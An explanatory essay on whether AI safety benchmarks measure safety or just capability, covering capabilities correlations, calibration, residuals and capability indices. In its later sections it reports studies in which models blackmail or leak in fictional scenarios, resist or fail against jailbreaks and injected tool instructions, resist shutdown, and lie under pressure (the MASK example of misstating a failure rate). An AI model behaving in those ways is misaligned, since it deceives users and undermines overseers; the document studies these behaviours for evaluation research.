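The capability score accounts for 96% of the variance in the two capability tests. On the safety test, B scores above C and D above E, so four models are one place away from their capability rank. The correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, which Ren and colleagues would write as 80%.

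Ren and colleagues used 12 capability benchmarks covering knowledge, common sense, reasoning and mathematics. They analysed 27 base models and 26 chat models (models trained further for conversation or instructions) separately. All the models were open, with 0.5 to 180 billion parameters. The capability score accounted for 78.3% of the variance in benchmark results among the base models and 70.8% among the chat models. When the researchers added GPT-4o to the chat models, it scored clearly higher than the others, so the models they had analysed were well behind the best ones even in 2024.

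A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* asked why the researchers didn't just average the benchmarks. Adam Khoja, one of the researchers, replied that the principal component gives more weight to benchmarks that separate the models better, but that an average would probably lead to similar conclusions. In the version of the study presented at NeurIPS, Ren and colleagues ran a related check by removing one capability benchmark at a time. No removal had more than a small effect on the capability scores of base models, but one had a medium effect on those of chat models. They did not report how the removals changed the safety correlations, and they did not try removing models.

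The correlation depends more on the kind of capability the score measures. TruthfulQA had a correlation of 86.0% when Ren and colleagues built the score only from knowledge tests, and 61.1% when they used only mathematics tests.

They also correlated each safety test with training compute, which doesn't depend on a choice of capability benchmarks. Where developers had not published this figure, the researchers estimated it as 6 × parameters × training tokens, which gave them figures for 21 of the 26 chat models. But among base models, compute and the capability score had a correlation of 96.5%, so a test that correlates with one will almost always correlate with the other, and agreement between the two results is weak confirmation.

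### How high is high?

Ren and colleagues gave two reference points for judging how strongly a safety benchmark correlates with capability. The mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams meant to measure much the same thing, have a correlation of 81.5%. Among chat models, pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%. A safety benchmark with a similar correlation to capability is about as close to capability as two capability tests are to each other. They treated correlations below 40% as low.

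Among chat models, the MATH benchmark had a correlation of only 61.5% with the capability score, even though MATH is one of the 12 benchmarks used to compute that score. Several safety benchmarks correlated more strongly with the score than MATH did.

The thresholds look more exact than the data justify. Even if the 26 chat models were independent, a correlation of 40% would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0% to 69%, and a correlation of 81% would have one from about 58% to 92%. The real uncertainty is larger because the models came from eight developers, and eight of the models were different sizes of Qwen1.5. A benchmark with an 80% correlation almost certainly correlates with capability among these models, but the difference between correlations of 35% and 45% means little.

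### Results by area

These are some of the results for chat models:

| What the test measures | Test | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| Answers people would prefer, rated by an AI judge | MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Graduate-level science questions, used in oversight research | GPQA | 77.7% | 77.2% |
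| Equal treatment of groups in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | HarmBench | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| Lacking hazardous knowledge of biology | WMDP | −87.5% | −91.1% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were strongly correlated with capability. The name of a benchmark's research area was a poor guide to whether it was one of them. Researchers have described both ANLI and jailbreak resistance as tests of adversarial robustness, but ANLI, a reasoning test built from examples that had fooled earlier models, had a correlation of 81.5%, while jailbreak resistance had a mildly negative one. The correlation also varied between the two types of question in BBQ, a test of social bias. It was −37.3% for ambiguous questions, which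 don't contain enough information to answer, and 76.8% for questions that do, because those mostly measure reading comprehension.

WMDP tests factual knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could help someone cause harm. Ren and colleagues counted lower accuracy as safer, so the strongly negative correlation between safety on WMDP and capability follows almost directly from the scoring. Any knowledge test would produce a similar correlation if its score were reversed. The correlation confirms that more capable models know more dangerous facts, but not that they are more willing to share them.

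Ren and colleagues concluded too much from GPQA's high correlation with the capability score. The NeurIPS version of their paper counted GPQA among the capability benchmarks, so the correlation is unsurprising. They went on to argue that many scalable oversight methods are repackaged capability research. But a debate experiment compares a judge's accuracy with and without debate on the same questions, and the gain it measures doesn't depend on whether more capable models also answer those questions better.

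At least one result may have the wrong sign. MACHIAVELLI is a set of text adventure games that measures power-seeking and harmful behaviour. In the NeurIPS version, its power-seeking score correlated at 46% with capability, which would mean that more capable models seek less power. In the later version, the correlation was −46.1%. The panels differed slightly, but the other two MACHIAVELLI scores also changed sign but stayed nearly the same size, so one version probably scored the games the wrong way round.

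### Base models against chat models

The NeurIPS version, with 24 base and 22 chat models, gives more attention to what further training changes. Ren and colleagues sorted safety tasks into three classes, which these examples illustrate:

| Class | Example | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves with scale | Spotting invented facts in dialogue (HaluEval) | 74% | 79% |
| Improves with tuning | Refusing to help with cyberattacks (the MITRE part of CyberSecEval 2) | −25% | 55% |
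| Unsolved by scaling | Lacking hazardous knowledge of biology (WMDP) | −91% | −87% |

The middle row is the most relevant to alignment techniques. More capable base models were slightly more likely to help with an attack, while more capable chat models were more likely to refuse. One explanation is that chat training has a larger effect on more capable models, so that g(c) in the earlier formula rises with c. A grid of matched models would show this as a positive difference-in-differences.

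The comparison is much looser than a matched grid, though, because the two groups did not contain exactly the same models and each developer trained its chat models in its own way. If developers put more safety work into their most capable chat models, the correlation would rise even if the same training helped every model equally.

A base model can also look safe because it is too weak to write a coherent harmful answer. In the later version, resistance to human-written jailbreaks had a correlation of −79.2% with the capability score among base models and −31.4% among chat models. Very weak models may account for part of the strong negative correlation among base models.

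### Why one calibration score follows accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers commonly measure calibration with the Brier score or the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, and lower is better for both. Across different models, the Brier score mostly reflects accuracy because of how it is calculated.

Suppose a model gives its chosen answer with confidence c. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let a be the share of right answers among all those given with confidence c. The Brier score is the average of (y − c)², and it splits into two parts:

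average of (y − c)² = average of (a − c)² + average of a × (1 − a)

The first part is the calibration error, and its square root is the RMS calibration error. The second is the refinement term, which is the variance of y when a share a of the answers is right. It is largest when half the answers are right and falls to zero as a approaches 1. (The Brier score in the study also covers the answers a model did not choose, but the same reasoning applies.)

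An invented example compares a weaker model that always states 60% confidence with a stronger one that always states 100%:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error (squared) | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Stronger | 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The weaker model is perfectly calibrated and the stronger one is overconfident, but the stronger one has a much better Brier score because it is more accurate. If a calibration technique lowers the stronger model's confidence to 90%, its Brier score improves from 0.10 to 0.09. This improvement comes entirely from calibration, since accuracy has not changed. The gap between the two models is 14 times as large as that improvement and comes from accuracy.

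Ren and colleagues correlated two calibration measures, the Brier score and RMS calibration error, with accuracy on the same questions instead of with the capability score. They reversed both measures so that higher was better. Among chat models answering MMLU questions, the correlation with accuracy was 95.5% for the Brier score and 20.1% for RMS calibration error. They recommend RMS calibration error for comparisons both across models and on a single model.

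The contrast is real but less clear on other data. The correlation for RMS calibration error was 38.6% on MedQA, a set of medical questions, and 47.9% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. The PIQA figure is above the study's threshold for a low correlation.

Removing the refinement term also discards useful information about how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. A model that states 100% confidence when it is right and 0% when it is wrong also has a calibration error of zero, but it is far more helpful. Only the refinement term distinguishes the two models. A benchmark with a lower capabilities correlation can therefore measure less of what matters for safety.

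### What the correlation misses about a technique

In the five-model example, suppose a technique adds 10 points to every model's safety score. The order of the models stays the same, so the correlation is still 80%, as it would be if the technique did nothing. A capabilities correlation therefore can't show that a technique failed on a fixed model.

Ren and colleagues tested temperature tuning, which rescales a model's confidence by a single number. In the NeurIPS version of their paper, it cut chat models' average calibration error from 39% to 18% and helped all of them about equally. In the later version, the correlation between calibration and MMLU accuracy was low both before tuning (20.1%) and after it (−8.2%). These correlations don't show that tuning roughly halved the error.

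An alignment technique can also improve results on a test that correlates highly with capability. Bai and colleagues found that large models did better on TruthfulQA after RLHF than before it, and TruthfulQA has an 81.2% correlation with the capability score. But because of that correlation, a higher TruthfulQA score for a new release is little evidence of better alignment.

The choice of models can also change the correlation without any change in the test. In the next example, safety has almost nothing to do with capability until developers apply a 15-point technique to the two most capable models:

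| Model, from least to most capable | No technique | Technique on D and E |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 |
| B | 57 | 57 |
| C | 61 | 61 |
| D | 58 | 73 |
| E | 59 | 74 |
| Correlation with capability | −10% | 90% |

The technique caused all of the improvement, but a researcher who saw only the last column might conclude that capability solves the problem and that no one needs to work on it.

The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. In the first five-model example, applying the same 15-point technique to only the two weakest models would lower the correlation from 80% to 10%. The commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* who questioned the method pointed out that benchmark developers could exploit this by including more models with safety interventions. He added that if future developers remove hazardous knowledge from their models, the correlation for tests of that knowledge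 will start to become positive.

Khoja replied that a correlation may not persist in more capable models or after new safety training. He called it a practical starting point for working out which safety problems will remain as models scale. He thought the method made most sense within one class of models, such as chat models, or even within one model family.

Restricting the analysis to one model family removes many differences in training, but it leaves very few models. A correlation of 60% across the eight Qwen1.5 chat models would have a 95% confidence interval from about −25% to 93%. Such a small sample can easily mislead. In Wang and colleagues' agent-safety benchmarks, for example, an apparent trade-off disappeared when the number of models rose from seven to 18.

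### Correlation and slope

A high correlation also doesn't show how many points capability adds. Suppose two benchmarks both have a correlation of 100% because models' scores rise in perfect order with capability, but the scores range from 50 to 51 on the first and from 40 to 80 on the second. If a technique adds 5 points, the gain stands out on the first benchmark, but a slightly more capable model could have gained as much on the second.

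The slope of a straight line through the scores captures this difference:

slope = ordinary correlation × (standard deviation of safety scores / standard deviation of capability scores)

Ren and colleagues wrote that a benchmark is easiest to misuse when both its correlation and its slope are high. The commenter nostalgebraist replied that, once the correlation is known, the slope adds information only about how widely the scores vary. He suggested reporting that variation directly, or reporting only the slope. Khoja agreed that it was more natural to describe this as variance across models. He said the researchers had focused on correlations because they wanted one standard measure for all the benchmarks.

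Khoja also noted that little variation in scores between models isn't always a good sign. Most models scored around 100% on MoralChoice, one of the ethics tests in the study, so neither greater capability nor a safety technique could raise their scores much.

### Why not simply hold the model fixed?

Comparing treated and untreated copies of the same model avoids most of these problems, but Ren and colleagues argued that norms like making this comparison tend to erode. Early research on how well image classifiers cope with corrupted pictures used metrics that controlled for general capability, but later work moved to tests whose scores track capability more closely. In BBQ, the questions that contain the answer were meant only for comparison with the ambiguous ones, but Google DeepMind reported results on them as a safety metric for its Gemma models. Once a benchmark becomes popular, developers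 have a strong incentive to raise the score in whatever way is easiest.

Ren and colleagues therefore prefer benchmarks that control for capability by design, such as RMS calibration error. Their argument is persuasive for public leaderboards, where readers see one score per model and can't check how the developer achieved it. It is weaker for research papers. Ren and colleagues say that holding the model fixed is still common in research on detecting unfamiliar inputs. And if a paper does hold the model fixed, its comparison isn't invalidated by other papers that don't.

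The study recommends reporting the capabilities correlation of every new safety benchmark, designing benchmarks with low correlations, and not claiming a safety improvement without differential progress. The second recommendation could favor noisy benchmarks, because noise also lowers correlations. If only a quarter of the variance in a test's scores reflects real differences between models, a true correlation of 80% will appear as about 40%. A noisy test could then be mistaken for one that measures something distinct from capability. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation is weak evidence about a benchmark's quality. Reporting how consistently a test ranks the same models when repeated would help readers judge whether a low correlation is due to noise.

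In the NeurIPS version, Ren and colleagues also recommend developing techniques that raise the correlation between safety benchmark scores and capability. This is compatible with the advice to look for low correlations because the two apply at different stages. Researchers should first choose problems that scaling doesn't solve, then look for training methods that make models safer as they become more capable. Once a method succeeds, they can move on to something else.

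A higher correlation by itself is a poor measure of that success. In the earlier grid, the technique added 10 points to the small model's score and 8 to the large one's, so it helped both models but made safety rise less steeply with capability. A technique that only made weak models less safe would make safety rise more steeply. Researchers would need to report the scores at each level of capability along with the correlation.

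Highly correlated tests can still be useful. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* limits its criticism to benchmarks that researchers try to improve on, and excludes "diagnostic" benchmarks, which developers use to check whether a model has reached some capability threshold. The post also notes that correlations change over time. TruthfulQA seemed less closely related to scale among weaker models than it later became, and the researchers thought the same might happen with sycophancy.

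### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ren and colleagues' capability score has practical drawbacks for newer models. It requires a result for every model on every benchmark, and a model's score is meaningful only relative to the others in the panel. Some benchmarks also become too easy to separate the best models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organization Epoch AI, is a current alternative that can compare models tested on different benchmarks.

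The index draws on item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a statistical model that estimates a capability C for each AI model and a difficulty D for each benchmark. Each benchmark also has a slope k, which determines how quickly scores on it rise. A logistic curve links them to the expected score:

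expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (C − D)))

Suppose one benchmark has a difficulty of 140, another has a difficulty of 160, and both have a slope of 0.1. A model that scores 27% on the easier benchmark has a capability of 130. A different model that scores 27% on the harder one has a capability of 150. Researchers can compare the two models because other models' scores on both benchmarks show how much harder the second one is. In practice, the method estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together.

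The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum. The index includes 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A model needs results on at least four to receive a score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the method, found that estimated capability rose roughly linearly over time, although the calculation used no information about release dates or compute.

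To find a safety test's capabilities correlation, a researcher can rank models by ECI instead of by the principal component. The rest of the method stays the same, and so do the objections about confounding and the choice of models. The index also brings some complications of its own:

- Epoch AI fits all the data together, so a model's score can shift when new results for other models arrive. A paper should therefore give the date of the scores it used.
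- Some results come from developers, who may publish only the flattering ones. Epoch AI adds its own tests and independent leaderboards to reduce this bias.
- Developers can train for particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that those of open models do so more aggressively. In a panel of open and closed models, the open ones may then rank too high on capability.
- The index uses the best score a model has achieved on each benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations. If researchers run the safety test at a lower setting, the two scores describe the model under different conditions.

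The choice of index may not matter much for broad patterns. *Frontier Lag* repeated part of its analysis with a rival index from the company Artificial Analysis, and two of its main results kept the same direction. The check covered only the 55% of papers for which that index was available.

### Is one capability score enough?

A single score makes sense only if capability benchmarks largely agree. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, or 73% in Ren and colleagues' notation. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A safety test with a correlation of 70% is therefore about as close to a capability test as a coding test is to a mathematics test. The benchmarks had a median correlation of 0.90 with the ECI, but that figure is partly circular because each benchmark contributes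 to the index.

All these figures depend on the range of models tested. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete and has results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, and benchmarks may rank those much less consistently.

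A standard formula for ordinary correlations gives a sense of the size of this effect. If a safety test has a correlation r with capability across a wide panel, and a researcher keeps only models whose capability varies k times as much, the new correlation is:

r × k / √(1 − r² + r² × k²)

With r at 0.8 and k at one third, the result is 0.41. The correlation has fallen from a level Ren and colleagues would call high almost to their threshold for a low one, even though the test and its relation to capability have not changed. Their panel ranged from models with half a billion parameters to models hundreds of times as large, so the high correlations they found may be much weaker among the few leading models a customer would choose between.

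A single score also hides differences in what models are good at. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and a model can rank higher on one of these than on the general index. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a forum post, gives each model four skill scores. It cites an earlier Epoch AI analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, as evidence that benchmark results vary along more than one dimension. A safety test could therefore correlate weakly with general capability and still depend heavily on one skill. In a mild case from the NeurIPS version, robustness to misleading worked examples in the prompt has a correlation of 80.0% with knowledge but only 47.8% with mathematics.

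## Judging a model against what its capability predicts

A capabilities correlation describes a benchmark, so it can't show whether one particular model is safer than others of equal capability. To find that out, researchers can plot safety against capability for a group of untreated models, fit a line and measure how far above or below it another model lies. This distance is the model's residual:

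residual = safety score − score the line predicts for a model of that capability

In the first invented example, the treated new model scored 78, and untreated models of equal capability score 73. The treated model's residual is therefore 5 points, and only those 5 points of the 8-point technique effect count as differential safety progress.

### Effective robustness in image classifiers

The method comes from research on image classifiers, which label photographs. Researchers often claimed that a technique made a classifier more robust because its accuracy rose on an unusual set of photographs, even when its accuracy on ordinary ones had risen too. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 classifiers to separate the two. They fitted a line to the 78 that had no robustness technique and no extra training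 data, and defined effective robustness as:

effective robustness = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is accuracy on the unusual photographs, and β(acc₁) is the accuracy the line predicts. The researchers fitted the line on a log-odds scale.

The 78 models lay almost exactly on the line when tested on ImageNetV2, a test set made by repeating the procedure used to make the standard one. Most of the robustness techniques also left models on the line, so their apparent gains on natural photographs came from better general accuracy. The main exception was training on far more data, and even that helped little. Three models trained this way were 1.1 to 2.1 points above the line, while another, trained on 300 million images, was 0.23 points below it.

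A technique can raise the residual while making the model worse, so Taori and colleagues also reported relative robustness, which is the treated model's accuracy on the unusual photographs minus the untreated model's. This measures the technique's effect against a matched baseline. In a test of whether classifiers cope with small changes between video frames, adversarially trained models were on average 6.7 points above the line. But among models of one common design, adversarial training lowered accuracy on the difficult frames by an average of 8.5 points.

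In an invented example, an untreated model scores 80 on the standard test and 60 on the unusual photographs, and adversarial training lowers these scores to 65 and 52. If the line predicts 45 on the photographs for a model that scores 65 on the standard test, the treated model has a residual of +7, even though the training lowered its score on the photographs by 8 points. A safety technique that badly damages capability could produce a positive residual in the same way.

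A residual measures the whole model rather than one technique, so it can also include an advantage that the model had before treatment. Suppose the untreated new model in the first example had scored 74 instead of 70, perhaps because of cleaner pretraining data. With the same 8-point technique effect, the treated model would score 82, and its residual would be 9. Only 5 of those points would come from the technique, but a researcher without the untreated model couldn't know that.

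### Where the line comes from and when it fails

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models to find out when such lines appear. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data usually moved it along the line. This supports using the line to predict what ordinary progress would bring.

Results on some tests did not fit the line, however. On images of breast tissue from a hospital absent from the training data, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95%. On wildlife photographs, models pretrained on another dataset followed a different line from those trained from scratch. Fitting a single line to both groups would have made one group look unusually robust, regardless of which techniques had been applied to its models. Fitting one line to base models and chat models in a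 safety study could cause the same error.

How researchers build a test can also bend the line. Taori and colleagues examined a test made only of photographs that the model ResNet-50 had labelled wrongly. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance, while scores rose steeply among more accurate models, so the researchers had to fit a separate line for each group. A safety test made of jailbreaks that worked on one model may have a similar bend at that model's capability level. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), Sanyal, Hu and colleagues show that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even reverse the relationship, so that models that are more accurate on familiar data do worse on new data.

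Even a straight line is of limited use if the untreated models are widely scattered around it. With n untreated models, the standard error of a new model's residual is:

s × √[ 1 + 1/n + (c − m)² / Q ]

Here s is the typical distance of untreated models from the line, c is the new model's capability, m is the untreated models' mean capability, and Q is the sum of their squared distances from m. Suppose ten untreated models have capabilities from 1 to 10 and s is 4 points. The standard error is about 4.2 points for a new model in the middle of that range, but 5.1 for one with a capability of 12. For the more capable model, a residual of 5 points would be about the size of a typical chance error. This is a common problem, because the models researchers most want to judge are often more capable than any in the comparison group.

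### Training on the test task

A capability score can mislead if some developers trained their models for the kind of test that produced it. This problem is broader than contamination, because a model can be trained on multiple-choice questions without seeing the ones in a particular test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) corrected for this by fine-tuning every model on the same task-related data before testing it. Newer models had appeared to outperform older ones trained with similar compute, but this advantage disappeared once all the models had received the same fine-tuning.

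The adjustment matters for residuals because practice changes a model's capability score, and so the safety score the line predicts for it. Suppose two models both score 70 on safety, but the newer one scores 66 on a capability test and the older one 60. If the line rises by half a point of safety for each point of capability, the newer model's residual is 3 points lower. If both models score 68 on the capability test after the same practice, their residuals are equal, which means they are equally safe for their capability.

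It is safer to equalize practice only for the capability tests and to measure safety on the original models. Fine-tuning every model on examples of refusing dangerous requests would give the untreated models some of the treatment and could remove the effect the study is meant to measure.

### Adjusting the correlation between two safety tests

Residuals can also show whether two safety tests agree for reasons other than capability. Researchers fit each test's scores against capability and then correlate the two sets of residuals. The result is a partial correlation. With ordinary correlations, it is:

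partial correlation = (r_xy − r_xc × r_yc) / √[ (1 − r_xc²) × (1 − r_yc²) ]

The subscripts x and y stand for the two safety tests and c for capability. If each test has a correlation of 0.8 with capability and 0.64 with the other test, the partial correlation is zero, because capability accounts for all of the correlation between the tests. If the correlation between the tests is 0.8 instead, the partial correlation is 0.44.

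This adjustment depends on an accurate measure of capability. Suppose capability accounts for all the agreement between the two tests, but the researcher's measure correlates only 0.7 with true capability, and its errors are random. The measured correlations between capability and the two tests fall from 0.8 to 0.56, and the partial correlation becomes 0.48 instead of zero. The two tests would then wrongly seem to share something beyond capability.

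Wang and colleagues used partial rank correlations in their July 2026 audit of agent-safety benchmarks. They tested up to 22 models from nine developers and combined each model's results on MMLU (general knowledge) and GPQA (graduate-level science) into a capability score. R-Judge measures how well a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are safe, InjecAgent measures resistance to instructions hidden in tool results, and AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task a model completes. A fourth benchmark, AgentDojo, covered only five models, which is too few to support conclusions.

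The researchers compared these benchmarks with three outside measures: success at customer-service tasks, avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and resisting jailbreaks. Higher scores mean better or safer behavior throughout.

| | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, unadjusted | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge (share of safe records recognized), adjusted | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
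| InjecAgent, adjusted | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm, adjusted | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

The only adjusted correlation clearly different from zero is the +0.72 between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance. Both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so the correlation suggests that they measure the same thing, not that either captures safety in general. When the researchers resampled whole developers, to allow for similarities between models from the same developer, the 95% interval was +0.17 to +0.97. Two models had no valid AgentHarm score, and if both had scored as very safe, the interval would have included zero.

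The near-zero results are much weaker evidence. With 18 models, a true correlation would have to be about 0.62 for the audit to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The audit would miss a correlation of 0.4 about two times in three, even though a correlation of that size could matter a great deal to someone choosing a model. The audit therefore can't establish that any of the three benchmarks is unrelated to task success or to blackmail.

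The choice of models also matters. The apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm went from −0.64 with seven models to +0.02 with 18. It still isn't settled, because leaving out one developer at a time moves the 18-model result anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39.

The choice of metric also affects how a model compares with what its capability predicts. R-Judge's official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. Among 20 models, F1 correlated with MMLU at +0.76, but the share of safe records recognized correlated at only +0.16. F1 also favors models that label too many records unsafe. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested, all of which can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. A model could therefore have a large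 positive residual on F1 without being able to recognize danger.

### Differences between developers

Wang and colleagues then expanded the panel to 41 models from 12 developers. They tested the new models only on capability, jailbreaks, and the blackmail and leaking scenarios (40 models). Models with similar capability scores differed widely in safety. DeepSeek-V3 avoided blackmail and leaks in 19% of decisions, Grok-4.3 in 70% and o3-mini in 99%.

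Much of the variation that remained after adjusting for capability was between developers. On a scale from 0 (developers don't differ) to 1 (all the variation is between developers), this measured 0.34 for blackmail and leaking and 0.57 for jailbreaks. Safety training could produce such differences, but so could pretraining data or agentic skills that MMLU and GPQA don't measure.

Within a developer's own models, the average correlation between capability and safety was close to zero, but the averages hide large differences:

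| Developer (number of models) | Resisting jailbreaks | Avoiding blackmail and leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen (5) | +0.80 | −0.90 |
| Anthropic (5) | +0.67 | +0.71 |
| OpenAI (8) | +0.64 | +0.59 |
| Mistral (4) | −0.40 | −1.00 |
| Google (4) | −0.40 | −0.60 |
| Meta (4) | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Weighted average | +0.26 | −0.14 |

More capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI tended to be safer on both measures, while those from Meta, Google and Mistral tended to be less safe. With so few models from each developer, none of the individual figures is reliable. Four models in random order have a correlation of exactly +1 or −1 one time in 12, so among three developers with four models each, there is a 23% chance that at least one will show a perfect correlation by luck.

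Residuals can understate the effect of a developer's safety training, because part of that effect can show up in the slope of a line fitted to released models. Suppose one developer's models have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 and all score 50 on safety, while another's have capabilities of 4, 5 and 6 and all score 80 because of better safety training. Capability has no effect within either group, but a line fitted to all six models rises by 7.7 points per unit of capability. The two developers' average residuals then differ by only 7 points, although the training raised scores by 30. Taori and colleagues avoided this by leaving treated models out of the fit. Researchers studying chat models usually can't, because nearly all of those models have had some safety training.

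Comparing models from a single developer avoids that mistake, but the comparison may include only two or three models. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) scored advice to people whose options are limited by war, statelessness or other circumstances. The feasibility of the advice rose by 0.71 on a five-point scale from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8, while its safety fell by 0.09. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.1-Sol, feasibility rose by 1.42 and safety by 0.49. Feasibility is narrower than general capability, but the contrast is another reason not to assume the same slope for every developer.

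### One alignment factor or many separate traits?

The audit found little agreement between its safety benchmarks, but *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, February 2026) seems to show the opposite. Petrova and Burden tested 24 models in 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and resistance to shutdown. They found that 95% of the correlations between behaviours were positive and that the first principal component accounted for 60.2% of the variance. They call this component a general alignment factor, by analogy with general intelligence.

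The factor correlated at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index across 19 models, so capability statistically accounts for about 52% of the factor's variance. If the models were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about 0.40 to 0.88, which puts that share between 16% and 78%. The remaining variance also reflects differences in pretraining and errors in both scores, so it isn't necessarily the result of alignment training.

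A correlation of 0.72 also makes residuals imprecise, because models scatter around the line by about 69% as much as their safety scores vary overall. For ImageNetV2, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variance in the study by Miller and colleagues, so the equivalent figure is about 6%. A score one or two points above the line could be meaningful for an image classifier, but would usually mean little for a chat model.

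*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, September 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Safety benchmarks said to measure the same concept often ranked the models quite differently. Some benchmarks agreed more closely with benchmarks in a similar format than with benchmarks about the same concept.

That finding may help reconcile the studies. Petrova and Burden used the same kind of conversation, five-point scale and AI judge for every behaviour, which could make the behaviours look more closely related than they are. The benchmarks examined by Desai and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues came from different teams and used different tasks and scoring rules. But shared methods probably don't explain the whole factor. Petrova and Burden point out that developers may train for many good behaviours at once, which would also make them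 rise together. Testing the 37 behaviours in several formats would help show how much each explanation contributes to the factor.

The studies also differ on whether more capable models are safer. The February study found a correlation of +0.72 between capability and the alignment factor, while Wang and colleagues found one of −0.44 between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks. The studies measured different behaviours, and the February study's models were generally newer. When Wang and colleagues added newer models, the blackmail correlation moved from −0.44 to −0.16 and the jailbreak correlation from +0.08 to +0.34. Both changes are towards the February result but small enough to be due to chance.

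Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on the bias benchmark BBQ ranks models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests, which fits Ren and colleagues' earlier findings in *Safetywashing*. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result developers report for a new commercial model. A researcher who plotted it against capability would be comparing two measures of nearly the same thing, so the residuals would contain little information about bias.

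### Separating honesty from accuracy

Some tests are designed to remove the effect of capability, so that no line has to be fitted to predict scores from it. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such test for honesty. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), MASK has more than 1,500 examples and compares what a model says under pressure to lie with what it says when asked neutrally for its belief. The pressure may come from instructions to promote a false story, a request to invent statistics or a half-written draft that contains falsehoods.

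Suppose a model believes that a product fails 10% of the time, but tells a customer 2% because it was told to protect sales. MASK counts this as a lie. A weaker model that believes the figure is 2% and says so is inaccurate but honest. TruthfulQA would mark both answers wrong. The MASK paper reports that larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and that simple interventions on a model's internal activity could improve honesty.

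An informal comparison of published MASK scores with three capability benchmarks gave a less tidy picture:

| Capability benchmark | Models | Correlation with MASK | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 28 | 0.15 | −0.21 to 0.50 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 24 | 0.47 | 0.15 to 0.71 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 26 | 0.52 | 0.23 to 0.70 |

Capability as measured by Humanity's Last Exam accounts for about 2% of the variance in honesty, compared with 27% for ARC-AGI-1. A model's residual could therefore change considerably with the choice of capability test, although the intervals overlap and each row covers a slightly different set of models. Leaving out Gemini 2.5 Pro, which lied unusually often for its capability, raised the correlations to 0.32, 0.59 and 0.58.

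These results don't necessarily contradict the original finding. Size and benchmark performance are different measures of capability, and many recent models perform better than older ones several times their size. More capable models may also have had more training in honesty. The comparison also counted every response that wasn't a lie as safe, including evasive ones. MASK classes a model without a consistent belief as evasive, which may raise weak models' scores and make the correlation with capability look lower than it is.

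### Dividing by size can create a correlation

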